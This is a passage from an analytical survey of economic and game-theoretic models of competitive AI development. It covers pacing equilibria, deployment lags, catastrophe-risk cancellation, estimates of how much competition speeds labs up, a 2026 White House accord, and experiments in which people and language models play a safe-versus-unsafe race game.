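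Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe. If r + λ is less than α and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, firms can do better by taking turns, with one racing while the other pauses, than by pacing. With r = 1.1 instead of 3 and a hazard of 0.7, pacing gives each firm 1.67, while taking turns can give each more than 10. Both firms accept repeated risks of disaster because a big lead is so profitable in this case.

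### Hidden progress

A grim trigger works only if a firm can see what its rival is doing. It is therefore less effective when firms keep each new system internal for a fixed time (the *deployment lag* L) before releasing it and profiting from it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's extension.

Suppose one firm secretly starts racing. When the first of its faster systems comes out, its rival notices and starts racing too, but the rival's own faster systems take another L to reach the market. During that time, the cheating firm competes against products that are still improving at the slower pace.

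During this period, the cheating firm's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5. With a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.7, their expected present value therefore shrinks at a rate of 3 − 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2. Once the rival's faster systems arrive, profits grow at 1 and the rate becomes 3 − 1 + 0.7 = 2.7. Counted from the first faster release, the payoff from cheating is

[1 − exp(−2.2L)] / 2.2 + exp(−2.2L) / 2.7.

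Pacing gives 0.4. Setting the two equal gives

exp(−2.2L) = (1/2.2 − 0.4) / (1/2.2 − 1/2.7) = 0.648,

so L = −ln(0.648)/2.2, or about 0.20. If the lag is longer than that, cheating pays and pacing breaks down. With a lag of 0.20, a cheating firm builds a lead of about 0.10 before its rival starts to respond, and it never has to give that lead back.

The same calculation gives the longest lag that pacing can survive at other hazards.

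| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.7, cheating gives 1/2.7 = 0.37 if the rival responds immediately, which is worse than pacing, and 1/2.2 = 0.45 if the rival never responds, which is better. So at this hazard, only the expected response keeps the firms on the threshold. At a hazard of 1 or more, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if the rival never responds, so pacing doesn't depend on the threat of a response and secrecy can't undermine it.

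In the middle regime, firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator who works inside the company, and say METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, could do this. Openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because in this version of the model joint racing from a level start is a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard.

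### A catastrophe too large to matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states race to deploy AGI, and the first to do so wins everything if its system is aligned, meaning that the system does what its makers intend. Call the value of the prize V, the cost of deployment I, the chance that the system is aligned π (pi), and the cost of a catastrophe to each state K. The state that deploys gets

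πV − (1 − π)K − I,

and the other state gets

−(1 − π)K.

The loss from a catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them, and deploying is better whenever V is greater than I/π. If the state instead compared deploying with nothing happening, it would deploy only when V was greater than [I + (1 − π)K]/π. Tan calls the values between these two limits the "suicide region", because a state there deploys even though it expects to lose by it.

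For example, if I = 10, π = 0.8 and K = 100 (invented figures), a state deploys once the prize V exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. If V is 25, deploying gives an expected payoff of −10 and letting the rival deploy gives −20. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the payoffs become −190 and −200. Deploying is still better by 10, and the suicide region now extends up to 262.5 instead of 37.5.

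In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back can expect peace. The damage from a war therefore lowers only the payoff from striking first, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the same figures, a state would strike only if a successful strike was worth more than 37.5, and this minimum would rise with K.

The cancellation in the AGI race therefore depends on what each state thinks will happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating and will deploy. If both states could wait without either deploying, each would get 0, which is better than −10. A state that expected its rival to wait would wait too, and the game would be a stag hunt. Tan sets the limits by comparing the payoffs at deployment. This comparison leaves out the value of being able to wait, which Tan leaves to later work, so that value can't affect the result.

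The same thing happens in Fudenberg and Koh's game if one firm is sure to race. If the firms start level, the other firm gets 1/(2 + λ) by racing and 1/(3 + λ) by pacing. Racing is better at every hazard, because the firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down. Their more hopeful results depend on the rival being able to slow down in response.

The cancellation also requires both states to be equally likely to deploy a safe system. If a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%, letting the rival deploy adds 0.1 × K to its expected loss. With K = 100, this equals the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy for a prize of any value. Under these beliefs, a worse catastrophe makes the state deploy sooner. If the two probabilities were reversed, the state would wait until the prize was worth 28.6.

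Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a disaster that does not end civilisation, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This is right if the warning only shows how bad a catastrophe could be. If both states also conclude from it that alignment is harder than they thought, and π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the deployment limit rises from 12.5 to 20.

Tan proposes ending the cancellation by making the state that deploys unsafely pay a penalty that its rival doesn't share. A penalty of 2K would make it wait until deployment benefited the two states combined, which in the example means a prize of 62.5. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller penalties would still help. Guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would have the same effect as the 2K penalty in the example, and with equal shares neither state would have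 a reason to be first.

Openness promotes safety less reliably here than in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If monitoring shows that the rival is years away from AGI, the leader has time to be careful. But if a state that is behind learns that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

### Waiting until the technology is safe

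*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from 2022, models two states competing over a technology that becomes safe once a state understands it well enough, which gives them a reason to wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. At level 3, it can deploy without any risk of disaster.

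Each state gets 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the states. Enmity is below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. A deployment can also simply fail, in which case the race continues.

Suppose the two states are level at knowledge level 2. If both wait, each is equally likely to win in the end and expects −e/2. Now one considers deploying the weaker version. This ends the race with probability p, and that probability includes a chance δ (delta) of disaster. The state gains e/2 whenever the race ends, but loses 1 if there is a disaster, so its expected gain is pe/2 − δ. It prefers to wait when

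ep ≤ 2δ.

If e is 0.3 and p is 0.5, for instance, the state waits if the risk of disaster is at least 7.5%. Making the disaster ten times worse, while losing stays just as bad, is equivalent to cutting e to 0.03, and the state then waits if the risk is at least 0.75%. The size of the catastrophe matters here because nothing bad happens while both states wait.

In this model, safety research can make a disaster more likely because states become willing to deploy their most powerful version of the technology. The draft calls this *risk compensation*. In one plotted example with e = 0.3, states always deploy that version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, but hold back if it is above about 20%. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall risk. Once the technology is safe enough for states to deploy it at every stage anyway, further improvements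 reduce the overall risk.

This is compatible with the finding that faster safety progress favours pacing, because safety improves in a different way in each model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress raises the level that firms can reach without risk. A discovery that instead lowered the hazard above the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 would remove the pacing equilibrium. The firms would race, and with a constant hazard that never ended, a disaster would be certain to happen eventually.

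The models also differ on which developer is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the follower adds no risk until it catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind may deploy a technology it barely understands if enmity is high and the technology has a good chance of working. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, so the risk falls. But that draft compares only the safest equilibrium in each case, and real states might end up in a worse one.

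### Where the models part ways

The table sets out the assumptions that lead to these different conclusions.

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Tan | *Safety Not Guaranteed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer can expect if it waits | Its rival may slow down too | Its rival deploys | Both may wait until the technology is safe |
| What ends the competition | Only a disaster | The first deployment | A successful deployment or a disaster |
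| Who can cause a disaster | The more capable firm | Whoever deploys first | Any state that deploys before level 3 |
| Effect of greater danger | A higher hazard favours pacing | A costlier catastrophe changes nothing | A riskier or costlier disaster favours waiting |

Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions suit companies that release one system after another and can respond to each other's releases. Tan's assumptions suit a single deployment that settles the competition, because the loser never gets the chance to respond. Such a deployment works like an unlimited lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. At a hazard of 0.7, pacing would break down, because a firm could break away knowing that its rival could not respond. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing would still survive, as long as the firms judged the danger correctly.

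## How much faster do competing developers go than a common rule would allow?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper by Gan, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In its main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

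Several of the inputs come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, and Gan assumed most of the others. The results therefore describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

### Capability, safety knowledge and danger

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the beginning of this "takeoff period" to 1 at the end. Each lab's total computing power, K, doubles every six months. A lab puts a share x of it into capability research and a share s into safety research, serves customers with the rest, and keeps the same split throughout. Three equations describe what happens:

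growth of capability = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

growth of safety knowledge = σ × y(s)

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of capability] × exp(−S)

In the first, φ (phi) is research productivity, which rises tenfold over the period because better AI systems help build the next ones. Gan sets ε (epsilon) to 0.5, so four times the compute doubles the speed.

In the second equation, σ (sigma) is the safety knowledge gained each month when 5% of compute goes to safety, and y(s) adjusts this for other shares. Gan's value for σ is 0.086, so a year of safety research at 5% adds about 1.03 to the stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later system by exp(−1.03), or 0.36. The third equation writes the earlier hazard equation in symbols, with h for state hazard and k for step hazard.

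A lab that cuts its research share loses less time than one might expect, because its compute keeps growing. Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22. Under the common rule the share is just 0.06%, but research still continues. After 69 months a lab has about 2,900 times its original compute, and 0.06% of that is more than all the compute it started with.

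### The value of a month

Like a pause, slower development gives safety knowledge time to build up but lengthens exposure to dangerous systems. Gan combines the two effects in the *value of a month*, V, the fall in accumulated hazard from one more month of delay. Gan calculates V as the hazard that a little more research adds, divided by the months it saves.

For example, raising the research share from 50% to 51% brings the end of the period forward by about 0.11 months and adds about 0.009 to the accumulated hazard. Dividing the added hazard by the time saved gives a V of about 8.3% a month. This is a change in accumulated hazard, not 8.3 percentage points of risk. If all the labs took one month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

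In the baseline, V falls as labs go slower. Any lab or rule-maker therefore keeps slowing down until V equals the loss from another month of delay. Gan calls this loss the *hurdle*, and it is much higher for a competing lab than for the industry as a whole.

### Two hurdles

If nobody causes a catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B and a chance p of also winning a prize worth Π (capital pi). Its payoff is

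exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πp),

where H is the average of the labs' accumulated hazards, T is the month in which this lab finishes and r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month.

Suppose one of three level labs considers finishing a month later. Discounting reduces its payoff by 0.25%. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Gan sets the prize at three times B, so the lab's expected stake is 2B, and the lower chance of winning reduces that by 2.5%. The two losses total 2.75%. The industry's accumulated hazard falls by V/3, since only one lab in three has slowed down. The lab accepts the delay if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%.

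With N labs, the same comparison is

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Here κ (kappa) is again the importance of arriving early, 0.075 a month, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could win, Π/(Π + NB), which is 0.5 in the baseline. Multiplying by N gives the competing lab's hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the labs finish a month later together. Nobody's chance of winning changes, and the whole of V counts. The only cost is discounting, so the rule accepts another month whenever

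V ≥ r,

or 0.25%. The competing lab's hurdle is 33 times as high.

### From hurdles to months

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs choose separately | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

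Gan calls the first row racing, although the labs could go faster still by giving up their customers.

The first year of delay helps more than the remaining 39 months combined. It cuts the accumulated hazard by about 0.75, or 6% a month on average, while the later months cut it by less than 0.6 in total. A national rule may not be able to delay development by much more than a year, because the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would catch up in about a year if American ones stopped. If the United States can't wait longer than that, the 47% figure from Gan's scenario applies rather than the 6% one.

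### How much of the difference is due to the prize?

Competing labs go faster than the common rule for two reasons. The contest rewards each lab for finishing before the others. There is also a *hazard externality*, because a lab that slows down makes all three safer but counts only the benefit to itself. Gan measures how much each one matters by removing it from the model.

Removing the contest first lowers the hurdle from 8.25% to 0.75% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Removing the externality then lowers that chance to 6%. In this order, the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%.

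Removing the externality first makes each lab count the full benefit of slowing down. The hurdle drops to 2.75%, a third of its original level, and the risk drops to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers the risk by the remaining 27 percentage points, only 39% of the gap.

The two orders differ so much because the externality triples every reason to hurry, including the contest, and this shared effect is counted toward whichever is removed first. Gan reports an average of 65%, which is a reasonable convention, though no single share is correct. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average is then 44%, so the externality matters more.

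### Adding labs and restraining one

With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0% and each lab puts 11% of its compute into research. The takeoff period lasts about 28 months, and the risk is 53%. With four labs, the hurdle is 10.6% and each lab puts all its compute into research except the 5% it spends on safety. The takeoff period then lasts under 15 months, and the risk is 81%. Each new lab in this comparison adds its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount of compute among more firms.

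These figures are based on the average of the labs' hazards. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, a fourth lab lowers the hurdle from 8.3% to 8.0%, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs have at stake. Each lab then goes a little slower, but the total risk still rises because four labs are creating danger instead of three.

Gan also holds one of the three labs to a slower pace and calculates how the other two respond.

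| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, a limit achieves less than a third as much when one lab adopts it alone as when it binds every lab. A lab that slows to 0.06% finishes about four years after its rivals and has almost no chance of winning the prize. Its rivals slow down somewhat, because each now has about an even chance of winning and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were worth less than three times B, rivals would instead respond to a small amount of restraint by speeding up.

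A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not last either. At the common rule's pace, a lab that secretly finished a month early would gain about 2.75% of its payoff and lose less than 0.1% to the added danger.

### Publishing every finding

A common rule would bring the hurdle down to 0.25%. In Gan's model, the same happens if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings.

When findings are public, no lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too. With private findings, a lab that does less research delays only itself and removes only its own share of the danger. Public research moves a frontier that all the labs use, so one lab's contribution changes the shared finishing date and the shared hazard in the same proportion. Each lab therefore faces the same choice as the industry and slows to the same 0.06%. Research has no direct cost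 in the model, so labs aren't slowing down to leave the expense to others.

Delayed or partial publication would bring back some of the reason to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, whom Gan leaves out. The model omits any help the findings might give criminals or terrorists, because its only source of catastrophe is AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

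The AI Futures Project applies a similar idea more narrowly. It proposes that American companies spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. If a company used this compute for capability research, its competitors would benefit without using any of their own, so auditors wouldn't have to decide which projects were really about safety. The group is wary of publishing all AI research unless other countries do the same, because Chinese companies could use it. Even a requirement to publish only safety research could make the experiments less useful, because companies may keep their best systems out of them.

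### Requiring more safety research

Safety research lowers the hazard in Gan's model, but competing labs respond by going faster.

| Compute every lab must spend on safety | Research share | Risk with competing labs | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

With more safety knowledge, a month of delay removes less danger, so a competing lab no longer finds the delay worthwhile. Gan isolates this effect by making safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept their research share at 50%, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Faster racing also cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain from larger improvements.

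Increasing safety compute fivefold, from 5% to 25%, also speeds up safety learning by only about 62%, because Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute used for it.

The AI Futures Project would combine its 25% minimum for safety with a 70% minimum for serving customers. This would leave only 5% for capability research, so labs couldn't respond by racing faster. In Gan's scenario, limiting every lab to 5% gives a 40% risk even if safety spending doesn't change.

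### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its AI models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks these controls
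- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. There is also no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The text says it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law.

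Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. The accord leaves each lab free to choose its research share, so the hurdle stays at 8.3%. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this. If the audits led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the risk would fall to 53.6%, as in the table above. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a related complaint in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, arguing that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers.

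Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from the model's setup, because nothing in the accord enters the formula for the hurdle. The labs in the model also know how dangerous their systems are. A real auditor might show a board that its system is riskier than the company believed, and the board might then slow down. Gan says the model can't be used to judge how well the monitoring would work. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so audits wouldn't necessarily give rivals the reassurance that makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

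### How much depends on the chosen figures?

The AI Futures Project gave its numbers, including the 18 months and the 75%, "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. In its example, independent risk assessments combined with a legal limit on each company's risk lower the chance of an irreversible AI takeover to about 40%.

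Gan works out how productive safety research is by treating the AI Futures Project's 40% chance of catastrophe as the result of a 12-month pause at the start. The pause adds 0.018 to the accumulated hazard and multiplies the remaining 1.39 by 0.36. The total is about 0.51, which corresponds to the 40%. But the AI Futures Project was describing continuous regulation, so the benefit of delay in Gan's model comes from a rough judgment about a different policy.

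The 6% figure extrapolates that judgment a long way. It assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same monthly rate for almost six years, which makes the final system about 80 times less dangerous than the same system reached in 18 months. If safety research ran out of useful work before then, the common rule would achieve less. If safety research achieved nothing at all, delay would only add exposure, and labs would not slow down either in competition or under a common rule.

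By Gan's formulas, a fixed research share also puts about 64 of the 69 months in the lower half of the capability range, although most of the danger is in the upper half. The AI Futures Project criticises fixed limits on research compute for this reason, arguing that time is worth more late in the process, when the risk is higher and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. A rule that let labs move quickly at first and slowed them later might do better, but Gan considers only fixed shares.

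The results are also sensitive to κ, which measures how much arriving early matters and which Gan fitted to an assumed research share of 50%. If κ were half as large, the labs would use 8% and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as large, they would use 95% and the risk would be 81%.

The fitted value of the prize also includes whatever the other forces in the model can't explain. Labs might think the danger is small. In Gan's calculations, if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past a 50% research share without any prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, so a lab that believed them would be in this position. In that case, persuading labs that the danger is greater might slow them down more than changing the rewards for finishing first.

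Gan can't reproduce the assumed race if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Fitting a 75% risk into nine months makes each month with a dangerous system much riskier, so delay has less net benefit. At a 50% research share, the gain from extra safety knowledge is about 11% a month for both a 9-month and an 18-month takeoff, but the loss from longer exposure is 6.4% for the 9-month takeoff, compared with 2.6% for the 18-month one. With the shorter takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. Such a short takeoff is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075 instead, the labs in a 9-month takeoff race at the 95% limit and the risk is 77%.

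The common rule maximises only the labs' combined payoff. That payoff excludes the harm a catastrophe would do outside the industry, which is a reason to go slower, and the benefits to the public of getting advanced AI sooner, which is a reason to go faster. It also excludes what the labs earn from customers along the way. The 69 months are therefore the pace that three labs would choose together to maximise their own future value, and a government acting for the public could reasonably choose a different one.

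## Do people and language models behave as the race models predict?

The labs in Gan's model work out their best speed from the rewards and the risks. In another family of race models, developers have less foresight and copy whatever seems to work for others. They choose between slow, safe work and fast, unsafe work, which is simple enough to turn into a game. In 2026 researchers published results for people and language models playing this game, and on the whole neither behaved as the theory predicted.

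### Developers that copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a population of developers that race in pairs. Reaching the goal takes W rounds of safe work. A *Safe* developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An *Unsafe* developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. The two share a small benefit b each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a large prize B. A developer that is always Unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that is Unsafe half the time does so with probability p/2.

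Now and then a developer compares its earnings with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The probability of copying is

1 / [1 + exp(−β × difference in earnings)].

When β is 0.1, a developer has a 73% chance of copying another developer that earns 10 more. A higher β makes developers more likely to copy those that earn more than they do.

In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Suppose s is 1.5 and p is 60%. Earnings per round are in units of B/W. If everyone is Safe, each developer gets half the prize, or 0.5. If everyone is Unsafe, each gets 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. But in a population that is half Safe and half Unsafe, a Safe developer wins nothing against Unsafe rivals and averages 0.25, while an Unsafe one averages 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.75 = 0.45. Developers therefore copy the Unsafe ones until everyone is Unsafe and earns 0.3 instead of 0.5.

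In general, developers earn more if all are Safe than if all are Unsafe when

p > 1 − 1/s,

but Safe developers do better in an evenly mixed population only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between these limits, developers who copy success all end up worse off, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this range. With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises to 94%, because one Unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

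In a long race the income from each round matters more than the prize. If b is 4, c is 1 and nobody detects unsafe work, two Safe developers earn 1 each per round and two Unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p), so being Safe is better for both only when p is above 50%. But a developer that starts Safe and then copies its rival's last move has the advantage over an Unsafe one when p is above 25%. When p is between 25% and 50%, developers end up more careful than is good for their earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking. That conclusion depends on measuring social welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

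### When some developers have more rivals than others

In the original model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues instead place developers on a network, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. A grid where each developer has four neighbours changes the results very little. In a *scale-free* network, where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, Unsafe behaviour becomes much less common in short races, including in the range where regulation would otherwise be needed.

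A likely reason is that neighbours copy hubs, which earn a lot because they take part in many races. With s at 1.5 and p at 50%, a hub whose 20 neighbours all copy it earns 20 × 0.5 = 10 if it is Safe, but only 20 × 0.375 = 7.5 if it is Unsafe. Unsafe hubs therefore lose their advantage as more neighbours copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues also found that the benefit largely disappears when they divide each developer's earnings by its number of connections, so that hubs no longer earn more just by being in more races.

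Some developers were then made permanently Safe, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In short races, converting the hubs sharply reduced Unsafe behaviour in the rest of the network. In long races, making only the largest hub permanently Safe was usually enough to make everyone in a population of 1,000 Safe, even when taking risks would have given higher payoffs.

This may describe an industry with thousands of firms in many markets. Few companies are at the industry frontier, and nearly all of them compete with each other. That is closer to the original model, which has no hubs.

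### The experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, reports an online experiment in which people played a version of this race. The researchers recruited 471 participants, and 340 completed it. Each acted as a technology company racing against one other participant.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

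The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected participants facing a 90% maximum risk to be more careful than those facing 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour in the race either.

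The group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe 64% of the time. One caption in the paper reverses the difference between this group and the 60% group, but the reported averages are clear. The difference is small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. The lower risk may not be the only reason for it, because the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

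The evolutionary model predicts a much stronger reaction to risk than appears in the data. When players reliably copy success, it predicts that almost all choices will be Unsafe at 10% and 60% risk, and almost none at 90%. To bring the model closer to the data, the researchers lowered β, which controls how reliably players copy success, from 2 to 0.01 and let players switch strategy at random more often. At that β, a player has only a 60% chance of copying someone who earned 40 units more, compared with 50% by pure chance. A model with this much randomness tends to predict middling rates of Unsafe choices, so its rough match with the data is weak support for the theory.

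### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. They used 2,888 decisions to estimate how a player's choice depended on both players' previous choices and on who was ahead. In the most detailed version, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.34. This would raise a 50% chance to 57%.

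The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice in the race (p = 0.11). The effect also depends on what happened in the previous round. The table shows the change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step behind, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in odds per step behind |
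|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +34% |
| Safe | Unsafe | +8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | −16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −19% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to choose it again when they were behind, possibly because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so the players in front include many who prefer Unsafe anyway. A simpler analysis, which ignores combinations of last choice and position, finds that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference is not significant.

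The rival's last move was a better predictor of Unsafe choices. After a player chose Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65% (p = 0.002). This fits the conditional strategies in Han and colleagues' model better than the unconditional ones. But the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout, gives weaker results for both the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and race position (p = 0.064). Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from differences between pairs.

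### Seven language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game in August 2026, each against a copy of itself. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of these are small, cheap models, not their developers' most capable ones.

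Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest, at 54%. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for the Gemini models. The next table shows how often the OpenAI and Google models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk, compared with people and with the evolutionary model when players reliably copy success.

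| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but the change was far smaller than the theory predicts. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average, which implies that it also nearly always chose Safe at 60%, where the theory predicts Unsafe. At that risk, however, two players who always choose Safe earn more than two who always choose Unsafe.

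People varied much more than any single language model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven. Every record of Claude Opus 5's play fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A language model can therefore match the human average without reproducing the variety in how people play.

Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%. When the instructions described GPT-5-nano's company as led by a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). The rate of Unsafe choices also didn't rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three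 players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

Changing the executive described in the instructions from the most cautious type to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For both OpenAI models, this effect was far larger than that of the maximum risk or of being ahead or behind.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues ran their detailed comprehension test only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected earnings only 17%.

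### From a £2 prize to a company's decision

Both studies are weak evidence about what AI companies would do. The people played for £2, and the language models had nothing to gain or lose. Participants had two minutes for each decision and could not negotiate with their rival, whereas a company has expert staff, a board and competitors it can talk to. Participants also saw their exact risk on the screen, while a company has to estimate its own and can persuade itself that the risk is low.

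A company with billions at stake might calculate more carefully than someone playing for £2, and so react more strongly to the level of risk, but it would also have more reason to win. The human experiment is more useful as a warning about the race models than as a guide to how companies would behave, since people who knew the exact risk still reacted to it much less than the theory predicts.

### A disaster that harms everyone

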